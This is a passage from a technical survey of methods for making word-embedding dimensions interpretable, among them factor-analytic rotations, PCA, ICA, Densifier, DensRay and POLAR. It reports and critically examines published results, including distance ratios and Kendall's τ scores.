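Park and colleagues trained skip-gram and GloVe embeddings, each with 300 dimensions, on English Wikipedia as of January 2017, which had 5.3 million articles and about 1.7 billion words of running text. They dropped words that occurred fewer than 50 times, which left a vocabulary of 306,491. They then applied the four named criteria, in orthogonal and oblique versions, to both embeddings and scored the sixteen rotated embeddings with the distance ratio. A ratio near 1 means that a dimension's top words are no closer to each other than to an intruder.

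| Embedding | Skip-gram, orthogonal | Skip-gram, oblique | GloVe, orthogonal | GloVe, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.385 | 1.248 | 1.225 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.398 | 1.289 | 1.222 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.386 | 1.261 | 1.174 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.145 | 1.102 | 1.081 |

The original embeddings scored 1.258 for skip-gram and 1.095 for GloVe. Every rotation except factor parsimony clearly improved on these scores. GloVe gained less, and its best rotation scored only slightly higher than the unrotated skip-gram. Park and colleagues repeated the test with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, and the rotated skip-gram vectors again scored higher than the originals.

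Quartimax and varimax scored almost the same on skip-gram, as expected from their similar weights. If quartimax produced a general factor, it did little harm, perhaps because one bad dimension in 300 barely changes the average. Parsimax scored best on skip-gram and varimax on GloVe. Crawford and Ferguson recommend parsimax to people who are confident that they know the number of factors, and varimax to everyone else. Nobody knows how many concepts an embedding contains, and 300 is just the chosen number of dimensions, so their advice would favour varimax. The skip-gram result goes against that advice, but a single embedding is weak evidence.

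Park and colleagues tried ten values of κ on the oblique rotations, and large values did worst. They used a version of the ratio that scores whichever end of each dimension has the larger values. For skip-gram, the ratio stayed near 2.0 up to κ = 0.0001, then fell to 1.81 at 0.01, 1.25 at 0.1 and 1.17 at 1. For GloVe, it had already dropped from 1.43 to 1.10 at κ = 0.01. Such small values matter because the column part weighs about ten times as much as the row part at κ = 0.01, and more than a hundred times as much at 0.1. The rotation then mostly evens out the columns, which many different sets of axes can achieve, and the pattern within each word's row has little influence.

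The lower scores of the oblique rotations are harder to explain, because these rotations should give a simpler pattern, as measured by the formula. Either a simpler pattern does not always make the top words more coherent, or the lower scores come from the changed distances discussed in the previous section.

Sparse overcomplete vectors, a rival approach that rewrites each word vector as a much longer one made mostly of zeros, scored even lower than the original embeddings. With 3,000 dimensions, they reached 1.089 for skip-gram and 1.050 for GloVe, and a version without negative values did about as badly. These scores are surprising for vectors designed to be readable, but the measure may put sparse vectors at a disadvantage. Two words with no nonzero dimension in common have a cosine of 0 whatever they mean, so distances may bunch together and pull the ratio towards 1. The comparison with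 sparse vectors is therefore weaker evidence for rotation than the gain over the original embeddings.

### Top words before and after

Park and colleagues picked five dimensions at random from the original skip-gram embedding and five from its orthogonal parsimax rotation. The original five included householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic and also money, toured, season, announced, banned. After rotation, the top words of all five dimensions have an obvious theme:

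- Social networks: twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet
- Cell biology: receptors, receptor, neurons, apoptosis, neuronal
- Places in the United States: pennsylvania, ohio, maryland, philadelphia, illinois
- Works of art: paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter
- Grammatical words: that, which, when, where, but

The change is striking, but five dimensions are a small sample. If only 55% of the rotated dimensions were readable, five chosen at random would still all be readable about one time in twenty. Other dimensions of the same rotation look worse. The top words of one are *criticizes*, *excelled*, *tended*, *much* and *criticized*, and those of another are *were*, *hoc*, *recently*, *their* and *had*.

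### The two ends of an axis

Those two dimensions do make sense when judged by the words with the lowest values, so a person who read only the highest values would wrongly discard them. The lowest values on the "criticizes" dimension belong to october, july, april, september and june, and the lowest on the "hoc" dimension belong to largest, oldest, longest, biggest and tallest.

The rotation formula contains only squares, so flipping all the signs in a column leaves f unchanged, and the formula cannot put the readable end on the positive side. Accordingly, the positive and negative ends scored about equally well on average, at 1.596 and 1.499 for the parsimax rotation of skip-gram. Within a single dimension, though, when one end was clear, the other tended to be unclear. The rank correlation between the two ends was −0.73 for parsimax and weaker for orthogonal quartimax and varimax, at −0.45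 and −0.43.

Park and colleagues use the name "selective distance ratio" for the version of the measure that scores only the end with the larger values. Parsimax again scored highest, at 2.442, compared with 2.045 for quartimax, 2.004 for varimax and 1.384 for factor parsimony.

They do not give a score for the weaker ends, which they left out, but it can be estimated from the overall ratio. This is the total distance to the intruders divided by the total distance among the top words. If intruders are about equally far away at both ends, the three parsimax figures imply a ratio of roughly 1.13 for the weaker ends, which is below the 1.258 of the positive ends in the original embedding. By this estimate, 300 rotated axes provide about 300 readable ends out of 600, and the weaker ends are no more coherent than before rotation.

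Flipping the sign of every axis whose negative end is clearer makes such an embedding easier to use. The top words of each dimension then come from its clearer end, and cosines don't change because the flip is a reflection.

In several of Park and colleagues' examples, the two ends of an axis hold words that often stand next to each other, rather than opposites like hot and cold. One dimension has "depends", "depend" and "rely" at one end and "on", "upon" and "onto" at the other. Another has "years", "month" and "weeks" opposite "many", "several" and "ago". A third has "that", "which" and "when" at the top and "consists", "includes" and "provides" at the bottom, as in "which includes". Each end needs its own label, because a label such as "time" would fit the positive end of the "years" dimension but would be misleading for a word with a large negative value.

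## Rotations that seek variance or independence

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, places axes by variance instead of simple structure. It puts the first axis in the direction along which the words are most spread out. Each later axis goes in the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many axes as dimensions.

### Principal components

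PCA can start from the singular value decomposition, which writes the embedding table as a product of three matrices:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the right singular vectors. An embedding with 300 dimensions has 300 of them, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, so V is an orthogonal matrix. The columns of U also have length 1 and are at right angles. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values from largest to smallest. Multiplying both sides by V gives

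WV = UΣ,

so V rotates the embedding without changing any cosine. The squares in each new column add up to the square of its singular value. If the columns of W have a mean of zero, these sums are proportional to the variances.

Zobnin came to this rotation through his interpretability score, whose total is the same for every rotation. V puts as much of that total as possible on the first axis, then as much as possible of the rest on the second. The result should also survive retraining. Suppose a second training produces the table WQ, a rotation of the first. Its right singular vectors are then the columns of QᵀV, and

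(WQ)(QᵀV) = WV.

Both trainings lead to the same rotated table, apart from the signs of the columns.

Some principal components recurred in both of Zobnin's 100-dimensional fastText models of the Russian Wikipedia. The early components of the two models shared far more of their highest- and lowest-scoring words than the raw columns did, and most matched a component at almost the same position in the other model. The later components did not match well because their singular values were nearly equal.

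For the four invented words from the first section, the squared coordinates add up to 38 along any axis. The two singular values are therefore equal and do not determine which pair of axes to use, though quartimax still finds the country and office axes. In a real embedding, the later singular values are close but not identical, so a small difference between two training runs can rotate the axes by a large angle.

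Even the stable components do not all match human concepts. Among the early ones in several Russian embeddings, Zobnin found some that grouped function words, foreign words by language, surnames, fairy-tale characters or grammatical forms. Others reflected the source text more than any concept, such as those that grouped words from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In Musil and Mareček's intrusion test, GPT-3.5 found the intruder in 27% of the questions for PCA components, slightly less often than for the original word2vec axes. They suspect that PCA packs so much information into the first few components that most of the others are noise.

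### When the data have preferred axes

Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, which removes the information that PCA uses. The axes can still differ in the shape of their distributions, meaning how many words have values near zero, how many have large values, and whether the large values are positive or negative.

If that shape is the bell curve of the normal distribution in every direction, there is nothing left to find. Take two independent columns, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of words at the point (x, y) is proportional to

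e^(−x²/2) · e^(−y²/2) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2).

The right-hand side depends only on x² + y², the squared distance from the origin, so the cloud of words looks the same after any rotation. No calculation can therefore recover the original axes from it.

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, defend rotation using a result that goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, that among distributions with independent columns, only the normal distribution is unchanged by every rotation. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that the old complaint that all rotations fit equally well is correct for normally distributed factors. If the factors are independent but not normal, the data contain some information about where the axes belong.

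Thurstone tested for this visually by plotting the columns two at a time and looking for "radial streaks", lines of points running outward from the origin. A plot with points spread evenly inside a circle, he wrote, "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in the principal components of a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words in them. The streaks did not line up with the axes, and varimax rotated the axes to align with them.

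### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) was originally a method for separating mixed signals, such as a recording of several people talking at once. Applied to an embedding X, it has three steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean, so that every column is centred on zero.
2. Whiten the result, usually with PCA, by rotating to the principal components and dividing each by its standard deviation. Call the whitened table Z.
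3. Find the orthogonal matrix R that makes the columns of S = ZR as far from normally distributed as possible.

The third step relies on mixtures of independent variables being closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves. One die gives each number from 1 to 6 equally often, the sum of two dice peaks at 7, and the sum of ten is already close to a bell curve. The central limit theorem generalizes this. If each column of an embedding is a mixture of independent properties, the columns are closer to normal than the properties are, and rotating the embedding to make its columns less normal can undo the mixing.

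Kurtosis measures this. For a column with mean zero, it is the average fourth power of the values divided by the square of their average square. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher when most values are near zero and a few are very large. If independent properties each have a kurtosis 30 above the normal value, an axis that mixes two of them equally has a kurtosis 15 above it, and an axis that mixes 300 equally has a kurtosis 0.1 above it.

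FastICA, the usual program, starts from a random rotation and improves it step by step. It generally measures a column's distance from normality with the average of log cosh(x) instead of the fourth power. This average is 0.375 for a normal column with variance 1. It is 0.093 for a column with the same variance in which one word in a hundred has the value 10 or −10 and the rest are zero. The program can use the squared difference between a column's average and the normal average as its score, so departures in either direction count.

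### Varimax as a relative of ICA

Whitening also simplifies the rotations from factor analysis. Every column of a whitened table has the same sum of squares under any rotation, so in the previous section's formula, f = (1 − κ)H + κV − U, V is now constant, as H already was. (These letters are the sums defined there, not the matrices above.) Only U, the sum of fourth powers, still depends on the rotation. Quartimax, varimax, parsimax and factor parsimony therefore all have the same best rotation, the one with the highest total kurtosis. On whitened vectors, varimax amounts to ICA with a different measure of distance from normality.

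Rohe and Zeng assume that the factors are independent of one another and that each has variance 1 and is leptokurtic, meaning its kurtosis is above 3. They prove that, with unlimited data, the varimax rotation then recovers the factors exactly, except for their order and signs. They also prove that any factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic. By preferring tables full of zeros, Thurstone was therefore indirectly checking the condition that varimax needs.

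For example, a yes-or-no property has a kurtosis of about 98 if one word in a hundred has it, but only 1 if half of all words do. Because 1 is below the normal distribution's 3, varimax would tend to rotate away from the axis for such an evenly split property. ICA does not have this problem because it squares the difference from 3. Factors with a kurtosis just above 3 are also hard to recover. According to *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022), halving a small distance from 3 roughly quadruples the amount of data that guarantees recovery, although less may be enough.

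Real embeddings seem to be far from this difficult range. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) computed the kurtosis of 300 ICA axes in each of seven languages, and all were higher than a normal distribution's. The median excess kurtosis was 30 for English and 12 for Chinese, the lowest of the seven. ICA looks for axes with non-normal distributions, so it could in principle find them in pure noise. This risk is greatest when there are few words per dimension, but the paper used 50,000 words for 300 dimensions.

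Better evidence comes from directions that were not chosen for being non-normal. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) examined the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from language models. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents and has no term for normality, but the directions were still much less normal than random ones.

### Four rotations of one whitened embedding

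Yamagiwa and colleagues trained a 300-dimensional skip-gram embedding on text8, an English corpus of 17 million words. They then whitened it, giving frequent words more weight, and compared four sets of axes by distance ratio:

| Axes | Distance ratio |
|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 |
| PCA | 1.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

ZCA is the form of whitening that moves the vectors least, so its axes stay closest to the original ones. The top words on these axes are hardly closer to one another than to an intruder word (a ratio of 1.04), so whitening alone does not make the axes coherent.

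All four tables are rotations of the same whitened vectors, so the distance between any two words is the same in each. The ratio differs only because different words reach the top of each axis. This avoids one problem with Park and colleagues' comparison, where oblique rotations and sparse vectors may have changed the distances. Still, the two papers' figures are not comparable, because Yamagiwa and colleagues used straight-line distances between whitened vectors and Park and colleagues used cosine distances. Park and colleagues also applied varimax without whitening first, so the table does not show that ICA beats their rotations.

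Varimax and ICA are closely related, so the gap between them is surprising. Varimax's use of fourth powers may be the reason, because it gives a few words with extreme values far more influence than the rest. A word with the value 10 counts 625 times as much as a word with the value 2 under the fourth power, but only about 7 times as much under log cosh. The number of iterations also matters, but less. In a separate test, ICA scored 1.42 with a limit of 100 iterations and 1.55 with a limit of 10,000, and both scores are well above varimax's.

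The ICA axes are easy to name. Yamagiwa and colleagues label each one with its top word, in square brackets. "Ferrari" has large values on [cars] and [italian], "kurosawa" on [film] and [japanese], and "sushi" on [japanese] and [dishes]. They picked most of their examples from the words with the largest combined values on two chosen axes, so the examples don't show how common such words are.

Musil and Mareček multiplied pairs of components from an embedding trained on fiction to find words that combine their meanings. The top words were rumble, booming and roar for one component and cats, predators and rats for another. The words with the highest product were growl, barking and purr. Multiplying components for clothing and the army gave fatigues, uniforms and regimental, but both examples, like the earlier ones, were hand-picked.

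Multiplying only makes sense if each component has a meaningful positive end, and most do after flipping signs. Musil and Mareček assigned every word to the component on which it has the largest absolute value. They called a component one-sided if more than 70% of its words fell at the same end, and about 360 of the 512 components were one-sided. GPT-3.5 also found the intruder more reliably at ends with more of these words (correlation 0.65). Musil and Mareček think the remaining components mostly hold noise, since ICA returns as many components as the user requests, whether or not the data contain that many.

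### The same axes in seven languages

If ICA finds real properties of words, its axes should recur in embeddings of other languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this with fastText embeddings of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, each trained on its own texts. They ran ICA on each language separately, then used a dictionary to match the axes. For English and Spanish, they took 11,965 translation pairs and computed how strongly each English axis correlated with each Spanish one. They matched the English and Spanish axes with the highest correlation, then repeated this with the remaining axes. The five axes that matched best across all seven languages were about first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals.

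To put a number on the correspondence, they used the matched axes to translate. They took an English word's values on the 300 axes, found the nearest word on the matching axes of the other language, and counted how often it was a correct translation. For comparison they used Procrustes, a supervised method that computes the rotation that brings known translation pairs closest together. They tested two collections of fastText vectors. One was the separately trained collection, and the other, MUSE, contains vectors that its makers had already aligned across languages. These are the average accuracies for translating from English into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian:

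| Method | Separately trained vectors | MUSE vectors | MUSE vectors, randomly transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 84.95% | 78.41% | 20.19% |
| ICA | 19.48% | 43.27% | 43.31% |
| PCA | 0.92% | 2.13% | 0.40% |

PCA's axes were also matched using the dictionary, so its failure shows that matching alone achieves little. With 50,000 words to choose from, even 19% is far better than chance. But on untransformed vectors, ICA does much worse than Procrustes. Yamagiwa and colleagues' description of ICA as comparable to the supervised methods fits only the randomly transformed data.

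The last column comes from multiplying each language's table by its own random matrix, which rotates and stretches it. Procrustes can only rotate, so it cannot undo the stretching. ICA is unaffected, for a reason that bears on the freedom described in the first section. Replace a centred table X with XS, where S is any invertible matrix, and whiten both. The two whitened tables are related by some matrix T, so that Z′ = ZT. Both have variance 1 and no correlations, that is, ZᵀZ/n = I and Z′ᵀZ′/n = I for n words. Therefore

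I = Z′ᵀZ′/n = Tᵀ(ZᵀZ/n)T = TᵀT,

and T is only a rotation, which the third step of ICA can undo. Provided that the program finds the best rotation, ICA leads to the same axes for every embedding that skip-gram's objective treats as equally good. Quartimax and PCA without whitening can undo rotations but not stretching.

This result also casts doubt on one of Yamagiwa and colleagues' explanations, that ICA is more accurate on MUSE because those vectors had already been aligned. The random matrices destroyed that alignment, but the accuracy stayed at 43%. The two collections probably differ in some other way, perhaps in the texts used to train them.

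### How repeatable the axes are

FastICA begins with a random rotation, so two runs on the same vectors can produce different components. Musil and Mareček compared two runs and found that a large proportion of the components in one correlated strongly with exactly one component in the other.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, applied a stricter check and got a less favourable result. They ran ICA ten times on the same kind of 300-dimensional fastText vectors and sorted the 3,000 components into 300 clusters. They scored each cluster by the similarity among its members minus their similarity to components outside it, so a score near 1 means that nearly the same axis turned up in each run. Only 118 clusters scored above 0.8 for English, 104 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese, so by this standard well over half of the axes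 from any single run are unreliable.

Li and colleagues then used statistical tests to match the 118 best clusters from each language. They found 26 groups of matching axes across all three languages, including one for the sea, with "boat, sail, buoy" in English and words for fishermen and whaling in Japanese and Chinese. Another 21 groups covered two languages. This supports Yamagiwa and colleagues' claim that languages share axes, but suggests that only a minority of axes are shared.

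Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar. Li and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364 and conclude that the matches agree fairly well with human judgement. But Fleiss' kappa measures how much the judges agreed with one another, so the value could be the same if they had agreed that many of the matches were bad. We can infer from the published figures that about 62% of the answers went one way and 38% the other, but not which answer was "similar".

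Both groups reran ICA on fixed vectors, so neither repeated Zobnin's test of retraining the embedding. An axis that appears in English, Japanese and Chinese would probably also survive retraining in English, so the comparison across languages is indirect evidence that such axes are stable.

ICA may not settle on a solution when applied to the internal vectors of language models. Liu and Han tried it on the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, using a million vectors from each layer. A standard run met the usual stopping rule in only two layers. Scaling every vector to length 1 beforehand raised the number to eight, because a few very long vectors had disrupted the calculation. Counting a layer as settled once 95% of its components had settled raised it to ten.

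### Related axes and their order

PCA ranks its axes by variance, but after whitening all variances are equal, so ICA axes come in no particular order. In *Axis Tour*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024) put related axes next to each other. They represented each of the 300 axes of a GloVe embedding by the average vector of its top 100 words. They then treated the axes as cities in the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. The distance between two axes was 1 minus the cosine of their vectors. On the resulting tour, an axis about Serbia and Croatia is followed by axes about Russia, then the Czech Republic and Poland, Germany, France, Canada and Australia. Axes for laws, courts, lawsuits and criminal charges are also consecutive.

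The average cosine between neighbouring axes on the tour was 0.244, compared with 0.017 for axes sorted by skewness, a measure of how one-sided a distribution is. If the columns were independent, even the best tour would have cosines close to zero, because the top words on one axis would not tend to score high on another. ICA makes the columns uncorrelated over the whole vocabulary and as independent as a rotation can make them, but words about courts still tend to score high on the axis for lawsuits. The independence of factors assumed in Rohe and Zeng's theorem therefore holds only approximately for words.

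Readable axes also let one explain a cosine. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the sum of one product per axis, so one can look up which axes contribute most. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of "ultraviolet" and "light", where the axis [spectrum] stands out more clearly in the products than in the values of either word. This cosine is computed after whitening and generally differs from the original. Rotating the centred vectors by VR, the PCA rotation followed by the ICA rotation, without the rescaling in between, keeps their cosines unchanged. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira also tested this version and note that its columns are no longer meant to be independent.

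## Rotations trained on labelled words

Factor analysis and ICA return axes without names, so a person has to read the top words of each axis and decide what they have in common, if anything. Another approach is to start from a concept, collect words that clearly fit it and words that clearly don't, and find the axis that best separates the two groups. The concept gives the axis its name, but one still has to check whether the axis also places words outside the training list correctly.

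### Densifier

Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, learned an orthogonal rotation from labelled words. Their program, Densifier, takes a finished embedding and a lexicon of words labelled +1 or −1, which for sentiment mean positive and negative. It pairs words that have different labels, such as "peace" and "war", and words that have the same label, such as "peace" and "like". It then trains the rotation to place words with different labels far apart on the sentiment axis and words with the same label close together.

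Let q be the direction of the axis, with length 1, and let e(v) be the vector of word v. The word's position on the axis is q·e(v), so two words v and w are |q·(e(v) − e(w))| apart. Densifier looks for the rotation that maximizes

α · Σ |q·(e(v) − e(w))| over pairs with different labels − (1 − α) · Σ |q·(e(v) − e(w))| over pairs with the same label.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and Rothe and colleagues chose 0.4 for sentiment in tweets. The second sum is needed because the first alone would give a high score to any axis along which words vary a lot, whatever their labels.

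The program improves the matrix Q step by step and, as in gradient projection, replaces the result Q′ of each step with the nearest orthogonal matrix. It finds that matrix by taking the singular value decomposition Q′ = USVᵀ and dropping the diagonal matrix S, which leaves UVᵀ. If the steps are too large, the replacement is practically a new random rotation, and if they are too small, training takes very long. Rothe and colleagues started with large steps and made each one 1% smaller than the last. The result fluctuated at first, then improved steeply over about 50 steps and levelled off, all within five minutes.

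Densifier can assign several concepts to dimensions at once. For English, Rothe and colleagues reserved dimension 1 for sentiment, 11 for concreteness and 21 for word frequency, assuming that the three properties do not correlate. The objective does not involve the other 297 dimensions of their English news embedding. Rotating those among themselves would not change the score, so they are no easier to interpret than before.

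### How well one axis predicts labels

To test the axes, Rothe and colleagues used lexicon words that they had kept out of training, except for frequency, where the training and test words overlapped. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two orderings pair by pair. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. These are the results for the news embedding:

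| Axis | Training words | Test words | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 7,633 | 952 | 0.622 |
| Concreteness | 14,361 | 8,694 | 0.623 |
| Frequency | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.361 |

The sentiment score of 0.622 is better than it looks because the test words have only two labels, so many pairs are tied. The usual version of τ adjusts for ties, but even a perfect axis cannot score above 0.71 on such a test. If Rothe and colleagues used that version, the axis correctly ordered at least 94% of the pairs with one positive and one negative word.

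The sentiment axis also sorts kinds of words that the lexicon lacks. In an embedding of tweets, #blessed and #happy are among the ten most positive words, although the lexicon contains no hashtags. The concreteness axis may partly separate parts of speech. All ten words at its concrete end are nouns, including tree, truck, kitchen and dog, and nine of the ten at its abstract end are adjectives, including fundamental, obvious, legitimate and reasonable. A high τ cannot rule this out, because the lexicon may have the same imbalance.

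Rothe and colleagues attribute the low value for frequency to the fact that embeddings are learned from context. Negative words tend to occur in negative contexts, but a rare word can occur in the same contexts as a common one. This is plausible, but the test probably lowered the score too. In training, the 2,000 most frequent words all had the label +1 and words ranked around 21,000 had −1. The test measured how well the axis reproduced the exact order of 1,000 words drawn from the top 5,000. About 400 of these would come from the top 2,000, which the training objective pulls toward the same point on the axis.

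Task 10E of SemEval 2015, a competition for language-processing systems, asked entrants to score 1,315 words and phrases for sentiment. The winner reached a τ of 0.626. Densifier reached 0.654 when trained on 12,601 labelled words with the Twitter embedding, and 0.627 when trained on only the 77 clearly positive or negative words from the task's own trial data. The 77 words were therefore enough to match the winner, and the lead came from the larger lexicons. In the news embedding, about 300 labelled words gave nearly the full result for both sentiment and concreteness.

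Rothe and colleagues also found that one dimension was enough for sentiment, since adding more hardly changed the predictions. Without rotation, predictions became worse when they used fewer than the first 200 dimensions, and with principal components they became worse below 100. Sentiment is thus spread over many of the original dimensions, but a single direction can capture it. Training a smaller embedding from the start does not achieve the same result, since 60-dimensional Twitter vectors scored 0.568, compared with 0.661 for the 400-dimensional ones.

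### An exact solution

Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, removed the need for training steps by squaring the distances. Write d for the difference e(v) − e(w) as a column. Then

(q·d)² = qᵀ d dᵀ q,

and the whole objective becomes qᵀAq, where A is the weighted sum of the matrices ddᵀ for pairs with different labels, minus the weighted sum for pairs with the same label. A is symmetric, and for such a matrix the direction of length 1 that maximizes qᵀAq is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A standard routine computes it directly, with no step size to choose and no random start. Dufter and Schütze call the method DensRay.

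The four invented words from the first section make a small example, with italy (3, 3) and china (4, 2) labelled +1 and minister (3, −3) and chairman (2, −4) labelled −1. There are four pairs with different labels and two with the same label. Averaging within each kind gives

A = [1.5, 6; 6, 36.5] − [1, 0; 0, 1] = [0.5, 6; 6, 35.5],

with rows separated by semicolons. Its largest eigenvalue is 36.5, and the eigenvector points along (1, 6). On this axis, italy is at 3.45, china at 2.63, minister at −2.47 and chairman at −3.62. Quartimax found one axis for countries and another for offices, whereas DensRay puts the two groups at opposite ends of one axis. On the axis at right angles to it, all four words lie between 2.4 and 3.7, which says little about any of them.

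The direction (1, 6) is also the difference between the two group averages, (3.5, 2.5) for the countries and (2.5, −3.5) for the offices. This happens whenever the groups are equally large and each word also counts as a pair with itself. The spread of words within the groups then enters both sums equally and cancels, which leaves a multiple of δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the averages. With a balanced lexicon, DensRay therefore finds the direction of the line from the average negative word to the average positive one.

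Dufter and Schütze compared Densifier and DensRay with two standard methods, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and support vector regression (SVR). A linear SVM finds the flat boundary that separates two groups with the widest margin, and the direction at right angles to the boundary serves as the axis. SVR is the version that predicts a number instead of a group. Dufter and Schütze cleaned the lexicons, removed words that appeared in both training and test sets, and ran all four methods on seven sentiment tests and one concreteness test.

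| Method | Mean τ over eight tests |
|---|---|
| Densifier | 0.580 |
| DensRay | 0.581 |
| SVR | 0.613 |
| SVM | 0.618 |

One of the two support vector methods came first in every test, possibly because of the cancellation just described. If two groups differ equally on two coordinates, but one coordinate varies ten times as much within each group, the difference between the averages gives both coordinates the same weight. An SVM fits the boundary between the groups, so it can give more weight to the steadier coordinate. Its axis can also be part of a rotation, because the remaining axes can be any set at right angles to it and to one another. Dufter and Schütze used a random set.

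DensRay is more reliable than Densifier. Dufter and Schütze drew 40 random training lists of each size for the concreteness axis. With lists of 512 and 2,048 words, at least one run of Densifier did much worse than the rest, but this drop disappeared when they left out the repair step after each update. Densifier can fit several concepts together, though, while DensRay has to handle them one after another.

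A named axis also lets researchers delete a property. Dufter and Schütze found a gender axis, dropped that coordinate and compared the cosines of occupations with "man" and "woman". In the original vectors, the occupation with the largest gap in favour of "woman" was actress, with a cosine of 0.46 to "woman" and 0.23 to "man". Afterwards it was lawyer, with 0.27 and 0.16. The largest gap fell by about half. Some of it remained either because other axes also hold information about gender or because the vectors for "man" and "woman" differ in more than gender.

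### Scales between opposites

Naming every dimension requires as many concepts as dimensions, and there is no reason to expect those concepts to be at right angles to each other. *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) drops the right-angle requirement and takes its concepts from pairs of opposites. The use of opposites comes from the semantic differential, a questionnaire technique that Osgood and colleagues published in 1957. People rate a word such as "love" on seven-point scales between opposites.

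POLAR starts with 1,468 pairs of antonyms, such as hot and cold, and subtracts one word's vector from the other's to get a direction for each pair. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026), which builds such axes in models that handle both text and images, explains that the subtraction cancels a large component that single word vectors share.

The directions become the rows of a matrix D, and POLAR looks for the coordinates p that rebuild a word vector w from them:

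Dᵀp = w

With 1,468 directions in 300 dimensions, there are infinitely many solutions. POLAR uses the shortest, which it computes with the pseudo-inverse of Dᵀ. A word's score on one scale depends on which other scales are in the list, so it is not a measure of how far the word lies along that scale. For example, if the only directions are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the word vector (0, 1) is at right angles to the first, but its coordinates are −10 and 10, because −10 × (1, 0) + 10 × (1, 0.1) = (0, 1).

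The example also shows that when the number of pairs comes close to 300, some directions are almost combinations of others, and the coordinates become huge and unstable. Mathew and colleagues leave this range out of their results. With many more pairs than dimensions, the shortest solution avoids the problem, but the geometry still changes. The dot product of two words u and v in the new coordinates is uᵀ(DᵀD)⁻¹v, which equals the original dot product for all words only if DᵀD = I. Even so, a classifier that uses the new vectors usually loses at most a few percent in accuracy.

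For users who want a shorter list of scales, Mathew and colleagues tried three ways to choose word pairs: at random, by how much words vary on them, or one at a time so that each new pair was as close as possible to a right angle with those already chosen. The printed formula for the third method picks the pair with the lowest average dot product. This favours a direction opposite to the existing ones over one at right angles, even though which way a direction points depends only on the arbitrary order of the words in the pair. Both deliberate methods beat random choice when there were few scales, but the differences disappeared when there were many.

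Mathew and colleagues used 100 words to test whether people agree with the scales. For each word, they showed three annotators the five scales with the largest values, mixed with five random scales from the lower half of the ranking. Each annotator picked the five that fitted best. The table below gives the share of words for which the annotators' top choices were all among POLAR's five. The next column covers SensePOLAR, a later version of the method.

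| Annotators' top choices | POLAR | SensePOLAR | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.558 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.312 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.187 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.004 |

The annotators agreed with each other on only 2.4 of the five scales on average, so high values in the lower rows are unlikely. But the test is also lenient, because the alternatives came from scales that POLAR had scored as irrelevant to the word. The result therefore shows only that its top scales are better than poor ones, not that they are the best of the 1,468. For "phone", the top five were mobile–stationary, fix–science, ear–eye, solo–symphonic and dumb–philosophical, and it is hard to see how fix–science or solo–symphonic describes a phone.

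A single pair of words is a weak basis for an axis because the difference between their vectors includes every accidental difference between the words. For example, the axis from "orange" to "apple" also captures the difference between a fruit and a computer company. DensRay would return the same axis as a single pair if its lexicon had only one positive and one negative word. Densifier can average out accidental differences over its 300 or more labelled words.

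### Separating word senses

Ambiguous words cause problems for every method that relies on word lists. In the GloVe embedding that Şenel and colleagues trained with thesaurus concepts, the dimension for taste had "polish" at the top and "kraków" and "warsaw" further down, probably because "polish" in lower-case text can mean either refinement or the nationality.

In *SensePOLAR*, Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) avoid this by using BERT, a 2018 language model that gives a word a different vector in every sentence. They took 1,763 pairs of opposite senses from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists each word's senses separately, using only pairs with example sentences for both senses. For each sense, they ran the examples through BERT, averaged the word's vectors, and subtracted the average for the opposite sense. The remaining steps follow POLAR. "Right" as opposed to "left" gets a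 different scale from "right" as opposed to "wrong".

In the human evaluation, which used 15 randomly chosen words, the first choice matched as often as it did for POLAR. For the first two choices, the agreement is 0.558 in the paper's table but around 65% in its text. In a second test, people saw the ten strongest scales for an ambiguous word and chose between two dictionary definitions. They chose correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but Engler and colleagues had picked the examples by hand.

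They also report failures, such as "doctor" scoring far towards guilty on the innocent–guilty scale. They suspect that texts mention guilty doctors more often than innocent ones because stories about innocent doctors are less interesting. The change of basis is another possible cause, because a word's score on this scale depends on the other 1,762 scales. Measuring the word's position along the innocent–guilty direction alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

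### Projecting onto categories

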